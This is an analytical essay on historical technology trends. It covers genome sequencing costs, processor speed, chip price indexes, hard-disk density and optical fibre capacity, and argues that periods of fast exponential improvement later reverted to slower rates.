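NHGRI's cost series exaggerates how abrupt the change was, because it left out the new machines until January 2008 and then dropped Sanger sequencing altogether. An average of the two methods' costs, weighted by how much the centers used each, would have shown a more gradual change.

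The acceleration could still be a measurement artefact if the product or the accounting had changed enough, and the product did change. The Sanger figures are for sequence that laboratories could assemble into a draft genome from scratch, while the later figures assume that laboratories match the fragments to an existing reference genome, which is much easier. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write, "The $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." The new machines also had no common standard of accuracy. The fivefold increase in coverage offsets some of this, since it makes the later genomes more expensive.

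The accounting is easier to check because Wetterstrand and LoTempio also give the centers' total sequencing budgets from NHGRI, which cover more than production costs. These budgets fell from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, while yearly output rose from 123,000 megabases to 326 million. The budget per megabase thus fell about 3,000-fold, from roughly $1,000 to 34 cents, and the published cost per megabase fell by almost exactly the same factor. The acceleration therefore does not depend on which expenses NHGRI chose to count.

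### Halving times before and after

The cost fell at very different rates over the life of the series.

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 13-fold | 19.5 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,743 | 923-fold | 4.9 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 1.8-fold | 48 months |
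| April 2015 to October 2015 | $4,211 to $1,245 | 3.4-fold | 3.4 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $525 | 2.4-fold | 63 months |

NHGRI compares its data with Moore's law, which it draws as a cost that halves every 24 months. The cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than that before 2008 and about five times as fast from 2007 to 2011. It then fell more slowly than Moore's law, halving every 33 months on average from October 2011 to May 2022. If it had kept pace with Moore's law over that period, a genome would have cost about $200 by the end.

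The years after 2011 have to be taken together because so much of the decline came in a single quarter of 2015. The halving time was 48 months from October 2011 to April 2015, but extending the period by six months reduces it to 18. The choice of final entry matters less, since ending in November 2020, when the centers were still producing a lot of data, gives a halving time of 28 months instead of 33. Calculated from the budgets, the cost per megabase fell somewhat faster, halving every 21 months between 2011 and 2019.

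Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the figures are in current dollars. Adjusting them for inflation of 2.5% a year would shorten the 33 months only to 30.

The earlier rate is also uncertain. The cost of Sanger sequencing halved every 16 months in the first three years of the series, but only every 26 months in the last three years before the switch to the new method.

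### Why the decline slowed

Centers could switch from Sanger sequencing only once, so later savings had to come from improving the new machines. The slower declines of 2009 and 2010 are consistent with the switch itself having produced the largest gain. But the new method was far from a technical limit when costs flattened in 2012. In 2015 the centers began reporting data from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system, and the cost per genome fell by two-thirds in one quarter. The chemistry was largely unchanged, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel.

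Another explanation is Illumina's market power. Its machines soon dominated the centers' output, and at the beginning of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures for the two rival systems, 454 and SOLiD. A dominant supplier can hold its prices steady while its costs fall. The cost per genome is consistent with this explanation. It barely moved between 2012 and early 2015, dropped later that year, and then changed little, from $1,245 in October 2015 to $1,392 in November 2018. It then fell by more than half within six months.

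But a company in a competitive market could produce the same steps by releasing a new machine every few years. The accounts record what the centers spent, not what Illumina spent to make the machines and chemicals, so they can't distinguish the two cases. The timing also fits imperfectly, because costs had begun to flatten about a year before NHGRI dropped the rival systems.

Costs outside the sequencing reaction explain the later years better than the earlier ones. A 2010 blog post, *the cost of doing sequencing*, gives a budget for one human genome: $2,000 to acquire the sample, $10 for ethical approval, $200 to prepare the DNA for the machine and $12,500 for sequencing. The total is $14,710 before computer support. NHGRI's series includes preparation but not the acquisition of samples.

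If preparation had still cost $200 in mid-2012, it would have been only 3% of the $5,985 cost of a genome, far too little to explain why the total stopped falling. By 2022 it would have been 38% of the $525 total, and halving every other cost would have cut the total by only 31%. Preparation has probably become cheaper too, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but any cost that falls more slowly than the rest becomes a larger share of the total and slows its decline.

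Medical projects grew from about 1% of the centers' output in 2009 to more than half by late 2013, and many of them sequenced only exomes, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. Isolating an exome takes an extra step, which may have kept the average cost per megabase high until the centers turned to whole human genomes.

Some technical progress does not appear in NHGRI's series because it made genomes better rather than cheaper. Machines that read much longer fragments cost more per base but can reconstruct regions that short reads miss. In August 2026 a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026), described the first complete genome of a living person, with the chromosomes from each parent assembled separately. Adam Phillippy, a senior member of the team, put the current cost of such a genome at about $5,000. That is almost ten times the last value in NHGRI's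 series, which is for a much less complete genome.

### Prices since 2022

Since the series ended, most new figures have been manufacturers' advertised prices. The American company Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022, as the trade publication GEN reported, and began selling it widely in February 2024. The company lowered the price to $80 (Ultima Genomics, 2025) and announced a $60 genome in October 2026 (Ultima Genomics, 2026). Illumina reached $200 in about 2023, according to DataHub. Complete Genomics, the American arm of the Chinese manufacturer MGI, went below $100 the same year, according to YesPress' company profile *Complete Genomics*.

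These prices include far fewer expenses than NHGRI's production costs do. Ultima's $80 genome was based on a price of $0.24 per million reads. At that price, $80 buys about 333 million reads of 300 bases each, which total 100,000 megabases, or 33-fold coverage. The $80 therefore pays only for the reads, not for labor, overhead, sample preparation or the machine.

The machine adds little to the cost per genome if a laboratory uses most of its capacity. Ultima Genomics (2026) sells its largest model for $1.25 million and says it can sequence more than 60,000 genomes a year. If the purchase price is spread over three years, as NHGRI does, the machine costs about $7 per genome at full capacity. A laboratory that used a tenth of the capacity would pay about $70 per genome for the machine, which is more than the advertised price of the genome.

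Laboratories may also need more sequence than the advertised price assumes. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes a 2025 project with about 900 human samples. The first 161 samples had average coverage of 43.8-fold, about 46% more than the usual 30-fold standard.

Less selectively chosen prices are several times higher. *Sequencing Costs*, a guide for researchers who train models on sequencing data, lists $3 per thousand megabases as achievable on most modern machines in August 2025. At that price, a genome at 30-fold coverage would cost $270, excluding preparation. Human Longevity (2026) sells clinical-grade sequencing to consumers for $599. That price includes interpreting the results and NHGRI's $525 did not, so the difference does not show that sequencing has become more expensive.

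The quality of the cheapest genomes is also in dispute. Illumina (2025) found that Ultima measured its accuracy on a benchmark that leaves out 4.2% of the genome, and that on the full benchmark Ultima's UG 100 machine made six times as many single-letter errors as Illumina's own machine. Illumina has an interest in that result, and Ultima has since changed its chemistry to improve coverage of difficult regions. Large customers still choose Ultima, and in November 2026 the company announced a major award from Singapore's national genome program (Ultima Genomics, 2026).

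Extending NHGRI's series with Ultima's newest price gives a fall from $525 to $60 in 53 months, a halving time of 17 months. Most of this apparent second acceleration could come from switching from full costs to the price of reads. Advertised prices were far below the centers' costs long before 2022. Complete Genomics offered a genome for $5,000 in 2010, while NHGRI's figure for October of that year was about $29,000.

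It is better to compare each company's prices with its own earlier ones. Ultima's fell from $100 to $60 in the 32 months to October 2026, a rate that halves the price every 43 months. Complete Genomics' fell from $5,000 to under $100 between 2010 and 2023, halving about every 28 months. Illumina plans to raise the output of its largest machine by 40% within 18 months but gave no price per genome (Illumina, 2026). If the cost of a run stays the same, the price per read will fall at a rate that halves it every 37 months. All three rates are close to those of the centers after 2011 and slower than Moore's law.

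New competition could change this. The national center in Barcelona installed Roche's first large sequencer in Spain in September 2026 (CNAG, 2026). The machine can analyze a human genome in four hours, but the center did not give a price. *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, reports that Ultima's chief executive thought his company was still significantly cheaper.

No one publishes full production costs for 2026 on NHGRI's definition. If the cost had halved every 33 months since May 2022, it would have reached about $170 by October 2026. A large, busy laboratory might match or beat that, so the decline may have sped up somewhat. To match even the pre-2008 rate, the cost would have to be about $80, leaving only $20 beyond Ultima's advertised price to cover labor, preparation, overhead and the machine. At the 2007 to 2011 rate, a genome would now cost about 30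 cents.

Genome sequencing is therefore a reversion. From October 2007, the cost fell much faster than its average rate for four years and then much more slowly for over ten, so the average halving time of about 13 months between October 2007 and May 2022 does not represent a new exponential. The savings from the fast years lasted. If the cost had kept halving every 19.5 months after October 2007, a genome would have cost about $14,000 in May 2022, 27 times the actual figure.

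## Processor speed and chip prices, from benchmark scores and price indexes

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The prediction came true, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, the rate now associated with Moore's law.

Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, explained the growth since 1959 by splitting it into three factors. The most complex chips had gone from one component to about 65,000, which takes 16 doublings:

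65,000 ≈ 20 × 32 × 100

Chip area had grown 20-fold, and finer lines had let 32 times as many components fit in the same area. Better circuit and device design, which Moore called cleverness, accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. He saw no reason for the first two trends to slow, but the newest memory chips had little wasted space left, and he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. Area and finer lines alone had produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, or one doubling every 21 months. That is close to the two-year doubling time he predicted for the end of the decade.

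Part of the slowdown may have come from a change in the sample. The Computer History Museum notes that Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

In the standard textbook *Computer Architecture*, Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025) dispute Our World in Data's finding that the two-year doubling has held ever since. Its first chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), starts from an Intel processor with 1.17 billion transistors, the newest one in their 2010 edition. Doubling every two years would have led to 106 billion by 2022, but Apple's M2 chip had 20 billion. Over the 13 years their projection assumes, the actual count doubled every 38 months on average. However, the M2 is a laptop chip and manufacturers sold larger ones that year, so the choice of chip accounts for part of the gap.

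### Processor performance since 1978

Extra transistors make a processor faster only if designers use them well. Hennessy and colleagues track processor speed with benchmarks from SPEC, a nonprofit that times computers on standard programs. They give each machine's speed as a multiple of the speed of the VAX-11/780, a 1978 minicomputer.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1986 | 25% | 37 months |
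| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 20 months |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 40 months |
| 2011 to 2015 | 12% | 73 months |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 97 months |

The doubling times here are calculated from yearly growth rates. The book rounds the 20-month doubling time to two years in one place and to a year and a half in another.

The growth rate before 1986 is the least certain because the series begins with only two VAX machines, which scored 1 and 5. The book also estimates that better chip technology alone would have raised microprocessor performance by about 35% a year, doubling it every 28 months. The acceleration is smaller against that baseline but still clear. By 2003, growth of 52% a year had made processors 7.5 times as fast as 35% growth would have.

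The extra speed came from new ways of organizing the processor. The time a program takes is

time = number of instructions × clock cycles per instruction × time per cycle

Processors of the 1970s had large sets of complex instructions, many of which took several cycles. In the early 1980s researchers developed reduced instruction set computers (RISC), which had only simple instructions. Engineers at Digital Equipment, the maker of the VAX, later compared the two designs. Programs for the complex design needed 75% as many instructions, but each instruction took five to six times as many cycles. Since 0.75 × 5.5 is about 4, a RISC processor was about four times as fast with similar circuits.

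Simple instructions are also easier to overlap. In a pipeline, the processor starts an instruction before finishing the previous one, and later designs started several in the same cycle. Small memories called caches gave fast access to recently used instructions and data. Intel kept its complex instruction set but made its chips translate it internally into simpler steps, so it could use the same methods. The sequencing centers got their largest gain from a single switch of method, whereas processor designers could use each new generation of transistors for deeper pipelines and larger caches, which kept performance growing quickly for 17 years.

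Heat was the main reason the fast growth ended. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard observed that transistors use less power as they shrink, so that a chip's power per unit of area stays constant. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30%, capacitance and voltage fall to 0.7 of their earlier values, and frequency can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Power per transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.7² / 0.7 = 0.49 of its earlier value, as does the transistor's area. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage without making chips unreliable. At a constant voltage, the same shrinkage halves the area but leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so each square millimeter gives off twice as much heat.

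Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that clock speed stopped following its exponential trend in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), chips already used so much power that further increases made doubtful economic sense.

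Designers were also running out of instructions that a processor could execute in parallel. A processor keeps its pipeline full by predicting which way each branch in a program will go, and it discards the work if the prediction is wrong. A modern processor core can have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. To predict all 15 correctly 90% of the time, it has to predict each one with 99.3% accuracy (0.993¹⁵ ≈ 0.90), and few programs have branches that predictable.

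In 2004 Intel canceled its fastest single-core projects and joined other companies in putting several cores on each chip. Programmers then had to divide their programs among the cores, and Amdahl's law limits how much this helps:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If 10% of a program's work has to run in sequence, eight cores can run it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and 64 cores can run it 8.8 times as fast. No number of cores can run it more than ten times as fast.

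Processor performance grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. An observer in 2002 would have seen 16 years of this growth and reasonably called it a new exponential trend. After 2003, the doubling time rose to slightly above its pre-1986 level, and it has more than doubled since. If the 52% growth had continued, processors in 2022 would have been about 190 times as fast as they were.

The benchmark times one program at a time, so much of a multicore chip's capacity can go unused, although compilers have split some of the programs among cores since 2007. SPEC also publishes a "rate" score, which measures a chip running several copies of a program at once. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, used it to extend a series for desktop processors. Performance doubled every 18 months in the 1990s, every 24 months from 2000 to 2004, and, by the rate score,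 every 33 months from 2004 to 2013. Growth therefore slowed even with the extra cores counted, but only to about its pace before 1986.

Neither series includes graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. This suits AI training but not most ordinary programs. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips in the largest AI training runs have doubled in speed about every two years since 2018, while processors on the SPEC benchmark have taken eight years. The reversion therefore applies to general-purpose processors, not all computing hardware.

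### The faster fall in chip prices after 1994

Chip manufacturing also sped up, but later than processor design. The industry measures its pace by the technology cycle, the time it takes to make the smallest feature on a chip 30% narrower. Because 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each cycle halves the area of a component. Byrne and colleagues put Intel's average cycle at 2.9 years from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the cycle had lengthened to about two and a half years. Chip features thus shrank at a faster exponential rate for two decades. The pace may since have reverted to the earlier one, if the 38-month doubling time for transistor counts is typical.

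Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, linked a sudden fall in prices to the shift from a three-year to a two-year cycle in 1995. He attributed the shift to stronger competition among chipmakers. Quality-adjusted computer prices halved every 49 months on average between 1959 and 1995, then every 26 months from 1995 to 1999.

Jorgenson then estimated how much information technology added to US economic growth by multiplying the growth of each kind of output by its share of total output. Computers, software, communications equipment and related services contributed 0.57 percentage points a year from 1990 to 1995 and 1.18 points from 1995 to 1999. Total growth rose from 2.36% to 4.08% a year between the two periods, so information technology accounted for about a third of the increase.

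He expected prices to keep falling but warned against projecting the acceleration far into the future. Faster productivity growth in the industries that made the technology depended on the two-year cycle, and no economic model explained why the cycle had shortened. The cycle lasted until about 2014, but the wider economic benefit faded sooner. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) found that information technology still contributed to US labor productivity after 2004, but less than it had in the previous decade.

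### Technology and profit margins

Chip prices can fall faster even when technology improves at a steady rate, if companies accept smaller profit margins. Suppose that the cost of making a chip falls 35% a year and the manufacturer initially charges twice its cost. If competition reduces this to 1.5 times the cost over three years, the price falls 41% a year during that period. Once the margin stops shrinking, the price falls 35% a year again.

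Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had in fact shrunk substantially. The company's accounts also make it possible to compare the effects of margins and costs, because

price per transistor = (price / cost) × cost per transistor

The table combines this split with the Federal Reserve's quality-adjusted price index for microprocessors. The last three rows give contributions, in percentage points, to the yearly price change. They do not add up exactly because the factors multiply.

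| | 1988 to 1994 | 1994 to 2001 | 2001 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly price change | −30.0% | −63.1% | −40.5% |
| Halving time | 23 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Ratio of price to cost | +2.8 | −5.3 | +11.2 |
| Cost per transistor | −32.1 | −34.7 | −25.5 |
| Other quality gains and errors | +0.2 | −25.0 | −23.4 |

The yearly decline in chip prices sped up by 33 percentage points after 1994. Shrinking margins explain about 8 points and cheaper transistors fewer than 3. The rest includes improvements that a count of transistors misses, such as larger caches and faster connections to the rest of the computer. It also includes measurement errors and any change in what buyers would pay for speed, so it is a weak guide to technical progress.

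After 2001 the decline slowed by 23 points, and recovering margins account for about 16 of them. This result depends heavily on when the last period starts. If it starts in 2000 instead, margins account for only 5 points and costs become the main cause. However, in Intel's own figures for its leading chips, which exclude research spending, cost per transistor fell by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005 without slowing.

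Margins mattered even more for memory chips. The same method, applied to the accounts of Micron, a large American producer, attributes 29 points of a 39-point acceleration after 1995 to margins and 20 to costs, with a negative interaction between the two making up the difference. Memory makers often build too many factories at once and then have to cut prices until demand catches up.

The changes in price trends were not just random variation. Statistical tests that search for breaks without a date chosen in advance find two in microprocessor prices, in the second quarter of 1994 and the last quarter of 2001. For semiconductors as a whole, they find only one, in 1995, with weaker evidence. Technology sped up too, as new manufacturing processes arrived more often from about 1993, but by much less than prices suggest. The time between new processes fell by about a third, while the halving time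 of microprocessor prices fell by almost two-thirds.

### How a price index can change the trend

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index (PPI), which includes the official record of US chip prices, microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009, and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. The halving time lengthened from 13 months to more than 11 years. Byrne and colleagues doubted that innovation had slowed so much, because benchmark performance was still rising 29% a year.

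The PPI compares the price of each chip model with that of the same model in the previous period. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later introduces one that is 40% faster at the same price. If it cuts the old chip to $214, to match the new one's performance per dollar, the index falls 29%. If it leaves the old chip at $300, the index does not change, although buyers can get the same performance per dollar as in the first case by choosing the new chip.

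Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release. It did so for about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have stopped cutting the prices of older chips, or it may have given large customers discounts that its lists did not show. Byrne and colleagues could not tell which, because Intel does not publish the prices customers pay for each chip.

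They argued that the producer price index (PPI) was implausible in either case. For prices at constant quality to be almost flat, new chips would have to cost more as they got faster, but the average list price of new chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013.

To avoid the problem, Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index, which estimates from many models how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighboring years they fitted

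ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d gives the change in price at constant performance. A chip introduced in the second year can lower the index even if no existing chip becomes cheaper. Their preferred version uses SPEC scores for 177 Intel desktop processors and only the prices from each model's first year on the market, before hidden discounts or falling sales could distort them much. Other choices give very different halving times:

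| Index | 2000 to 2004 | 2004 to 2009 | 2009 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | 13 months | 28 months | 134 months |
| Performance, first-year prices (preferred) | 15 months | 13 months | 15 months |
| Performance, all prices | 16 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| Technical features, first-year prices | 16 months | 42 months | 55 months |

All four price indexes agree until 2004, while Intel was still cutting the prices of its older chips. The index based on technical features then falls more slowly because it relies heavily on clock speed, which had stopped rising. It doesn't capture most of the improvement from other design changes.

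The economist Kenneth Flamm also used technical features and found a marked slowdown. He was skeptical about hidden discounts, having found no significant change after 2006 in the relation between Intel's list prices and retail prices. Byrne and colleagues replied that large computer makers could have received discounts that retail buyers did not. They cited a report that Intel had paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

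The preferred index probably makes the decline look steadier than it was. From 2000 to 2003 a chip that was 1% faster cost about 1% more, but after 2006 it cost 2% to 3% more. The index therefore gave more weight to each gain in speed just as those gains were getting smaller. A simpler calculation divides the growth in performance by the average change in new chips' list prices. It shows performance per dollar doubling about every 18 months from 2000 to 2004 and every 22 months from 2004 to 2013, a small slowdown compared with the PPI's.

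The average for 2009 to 2013 also depends heavily on one year. The index fell 64% between 2010 and 2011 but only 22% between 2012 and 2013, a rate that would halve prices every 33 months. Laptop processor prices fell more slowly than desktop ones throughout. Sophie Sun's undergraduate thesis, which Byrne and colleagues cite, found declines of 20% to 30% a year over about a decade, with some slowing after 2010.

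The PPI had also distorted the start of the acceleration. As Jorgenson explained, it did not hold chip quality constant before 1997, and the bureau never revised the older figures. Anyone relying on the PPI alone would have missed the 1994 break and could have mistaken the 1997 change of method for a sudden acceleration.

In the PPI, the decline in microprocessor prices sped up and then returned to a slower rate. The preferred index instead shows a new, faster exponential decline, with prices halving about every 14 months from 2000 to 2013, compared with every 23 months before 1994. The case for a new exponential is stronger, at least until about 2012.

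The cost of a given level of processor performance has probably not kept halving every 15 months. Performance has grown only 9% a year since 2015, so list prices would have to fall about 37% a year to sustain that pace. Even when performance was growing much faster, list prices fell only 11% a year. The decline in the price of general-purpose processing has therefore probably slowed back down, about a decade after the growth in processor speed did.

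## Disk density, fibre capacity and internet traffic, from engineering records and traffic counts

Growth in the data density of magnetic disks, the capacity of optical fibres and internet traffic also sped up in the 1990s. At their fastest, disk density doubled every 12 months, fibre capacity about every 11 months and internet traffic about every four months. Traffic grew that fast for only two years, and growth in disk density and fibre capacity slowed soon after 2000.

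### Disk density since 1956

The areal density of a disk is the bits per inch of track times the tracks per inch. IBM's first disk drive, from 1956, had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. A large drive from 2021 stored 1,146 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1971 | 50% | 21 months |
| 1971 to 1991 | 25% | 37 months |
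| 1991 to the late 1990s | 60% | 18 months |
| Late 1990s to 2002 | 100% | 12 months |
| 2002 to 2011 | 30% | 32 months |
| 2011 to 2021 | 4% | about 190 months |
| 2021 to 2026 | about 17% | about 54 months |

The rates up to 1991 come from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, and those from 1991 to 2002 come from Grochowski and Halem's *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (2003). The later rates are calculated from individual densities. Grochowski and Halem's figures imply about 70 gigabits per square inch in 2002, and eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density* gives 744 for 2011. Gardner's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* (2022) takes the 2021 figure from Seagate's published specifications. The last row uses data per disk, which rose from 2 terabytes in the 2021 drive to 4 in early 2026.

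An observer in 2002 would have seen disk density growth still accelerating, because the doubling time had fallen from 37 months to 18 and then to 12. The drop to 18 months mostly restored an old pace, since density had grown 50% a year until 1971, but the drop to 12 had no precedent.

Better read heads made much of this growth possible. Thompson and Best described the problem with older heads in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000). Those heads used a coil, in which each passing bit induced a small voltage. Halving every dimension of the bits and the head fits four times as many bits on the disk, but smaller bits produce a weaker signal, and the faster electronics they need pick up more noise.

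IBM introduced the magnetoresistive head around 1991. It passes a current through a thin strip of metal whose resistance changes with the magnetic field, which gives a stronger signal than a small coil can. Giant magnetoresistive heads followed in the late 1990s. They use a stack of magnetic and nonmagnetic layers, each nanometers thick. The stack's resistance changes much more in the same field, so these heads can read even smaller bits.

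Thompson and Best also credited competition from new parts suppliers and a shift to small drives, which took less time to design. They suspected that IBM's decision to compete through technology rather than cost had pushed growth above what a normal market would sustain.

### Why small magnetic grains lose data

Each bit covers a patch of tiny magnetic grains. The grains lie at random, so a bit needs a few hundred of them to give a clean signal, and smaller bits therefore need smaller grains. But heat can flip a grain's magnetization if the grain is too small. The average time before this happens is

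lifetime = (1 / f) × exp(K × V / (k × T))

Here V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit of volume that holds its magnetization in place, and k × T is the thermal energy at temperature T. The factor f is the number of chances per second to flip, typically about a billion. If K × V is 60 times the thermal energy, a grain keeps its magnetization for billions of years. Halving the grain's volume reduces the ratio to 30, and the grain flips after about three hours.

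Halving a grain's dimensions reduces its volume to an eighth, so manufacturers could not shrink grains this way for long. Thompson and Best expected simple shrinking to fail at about 40 gigabits per square inch and design changes to extend the limit to between 100 and 200. They predicted trouble within five years and then a return to slower growth. Earlier engineers had predicted limits of 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, but drives in 2000 already stored nearly a hundred times the highest of these. Thompson and Best's forecast was right, as density rose only about 1.6-fold between 2002 and 2005, to 110 gigabits per square inch.

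Manufacturers then switched to perpendicular recording, which magnetizes the grains upright instead of flat. This lets the head apply a stronger field, so manufacturers could use materials with a higher K. Density grew 41% a year from 2006 to 2011, but by 2023 perpendicular recording had nearly reached its own limit of about 1,200 gigabits, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*.

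In *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn report that disk density grew 14% a year over eight years and that the rate was falling. Flash density was growing 33% a year and tape density 25%, with no sign of slowing, so weak demand for storage is unlikely to explain the slowdown in disks.

A temporary shock does not explain the slowdown either. Muehlhauser and Rieber attributed a pause in the fall of disk prices to floods that destroyed factories in Thailand in October 2011. Floods can raise prices for a year or two, but they would not keep density almost flat for a decade.

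### Kryder's law and heat-assisted recording

*Kryder's Law*, a 2005 Scientific American article, named the growth of disk density after Mark Kryder, Seagate's chief technology officer. By the article's figures, disk density grew from about 100 megabits per square inch in 1990 to 110 gigabits in 2005, a doubling every 18 months. That is the same rate the article gave for processor speed, which it called a snail's pace by comparison.

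The article gave no formula, and later writers gave different ones. The Register (2014) took the law to mean that density more than doubles every two years, while Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* put the doubling time at 13 months.

Kryder (2006), in *Seventy Years of Disk Drives*, assumed growth of 40% a year, or a doubling every 25 months, and predicted densities of 500 gigabits per square inch in 2010, 2,000 in 2014 and 14,000 in 2020. The first prediction was about right, since 40% growth from 500 would have given 700 in 2011 and the actual figure was 744. But drives reached only 1,000 in 2014, and the 2021 figure of 1,146 was a twelfth of the prediction for 2020.

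Kryder was right about the physical limit. He expected perpendicular recording to stop at about 1,000 gigabits around 2012. But he wrongly assumed that its successor would be ready in time. A much more cautious forecast by the market research firm IHS also failed. In the report that gave the 2011 density, IHS expected growth of 19% a year, to 1,800 gigabits by 2016.

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives-What Comes Next?*, used the same 40% rate to project that a small drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 terabytes by 2020. They doubted that flash memory could compete, and *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on their study, said flash would reach its technical limits before 2020. Instead, flash drives took over much of the market for small hard disks, and manufacturers released no new 2.5-inch models between 2018 and early 2022.

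Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) succeeded perpendicular recording. A material with a high K keeps even very small grains stable, but no head can produce a field strong enough to write on it at normal temperatures. HAMR uses a laser to heat a tiny spot to more than 400 °C, so that a weaker field can write on it. The spot then cools in less than a nanosecond and holds its magnetization.

Seagate began working on HAMR in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012. Kryder had forecast HAMR products with 3 terabytes per disk for 2014, but they arrived in volume about ten years late. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Seagate had been shipping HAMR drives in volume for more than 15 months. That month Seagate also began shipping 44-terabyte drives with ten disks each, according to Tom's Hardware (*Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives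 with HAMR tech to data centers*). Seagate was still the only company mass-producing HAMR drives, according to heise online (*Seagate Mozaic 4+*).

HAMR has ended the stall, but growth remains slower than the 25% a year of the 1970s and 1980s. *AI Driven Mass-Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) gives capacities of 4 terabytes per disk with HAMR and 2.4 without it. Seagate plans to ship drives with 5 terabytes per disk in 2028, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). Capacity per disk would then have grown 14% a year from 2021 to 2028. Demand is not limiting growth, since most of Seagate's drives are sold out through 2028, according to Shilov's *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (2026).

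Seagate had demonstrated 6.5 terabytes per disk in the laboratory by 2025, and El Batal and Prohofsky expect products within about five years of a demonstration. If such disks go on sale in 2030, capacity per disk will have grown by an average of about 13% a year from 2026.

### More wavelengths in each fiber

The capacity of an optical fiber is

capacity = number of wavelengths × bits per second on each

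For the first decade and a half, telephone companies usually sent one wavelength through each fiber and raised its bit rate. Light weakens as it travels, so every few tens of kilometers a device called a regenerator converted the signal to electricity, cleaned it up and sent it on as light. A second wavelength would have needed its own regenerator at every site.

The optical amplifier removed this cost. It contains a length of fibre with added erbium atoms, which a laser supplies with energy. When a signal passes through, the atoms release that energy as extra light, amplifying a whole band of wavelengths at once. Many channels could therefore share one amplifier, much as many DNA fragments share one sequencing machine. A telephone company could then add a wavelength just by installing a new transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other.

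The capacity of commercial fibre systems doubled about every 29 months from 1977 to about 1991, and about every 11 months from 1995 to around 2001. AT&T's first live telephone traffic over fibre, in 1977, ran at 45 megabits per second, and by about 1991 systems on sale carried 2.5 gigabits per second. In 1995 manufacturers offered eight wavelengths of 2.5 gigabits per second each, and around 2001 they offered up to 160 wavelengths of 10 gigabits per second each, an 80-fold increase in total capacity. Both doubling times are approximate, because choosing other products or dates would move them by several months.

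Few engineers had expected so much growth. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001), telephone companies and their suppliers argued around 1990 that they would not need multiple wavelengths. In 1995 the common view was that eight would be enough for the foreseeable future.

Growth then slowed. Essiambre and Tkach (2012), in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks*, found that the capacity of a single fibre had grown 10,000-fold in three decades but only tenfold in the last. Capacity therefore doubled every 24 months on average over the first two decades and every 36 months in the third. The 24-month average hides most of the acceleration because it combines the slow 1980s with the fast 1990s.

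Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* reports slightly more than hundredfold growth over two decades, which also gives a doubling time of about 36 months. That is about 26% a year, not the 40% Nokia gives, which would have produced more than 800-fold growth over the same period.

Growth in laboratory records slowed at about the same time. Several teams sent about 1 terabit per second through a single fibre in 1996. Others reached about 10 terabits per second in 2001 and 100 in 2011, so the doubling time rose from 18 months to 36. These experiments typically covered short distances and used equipment that was not sold commercially. Commercial systems passed 1 terabit per second around 2000, four or five years after the laboratories.

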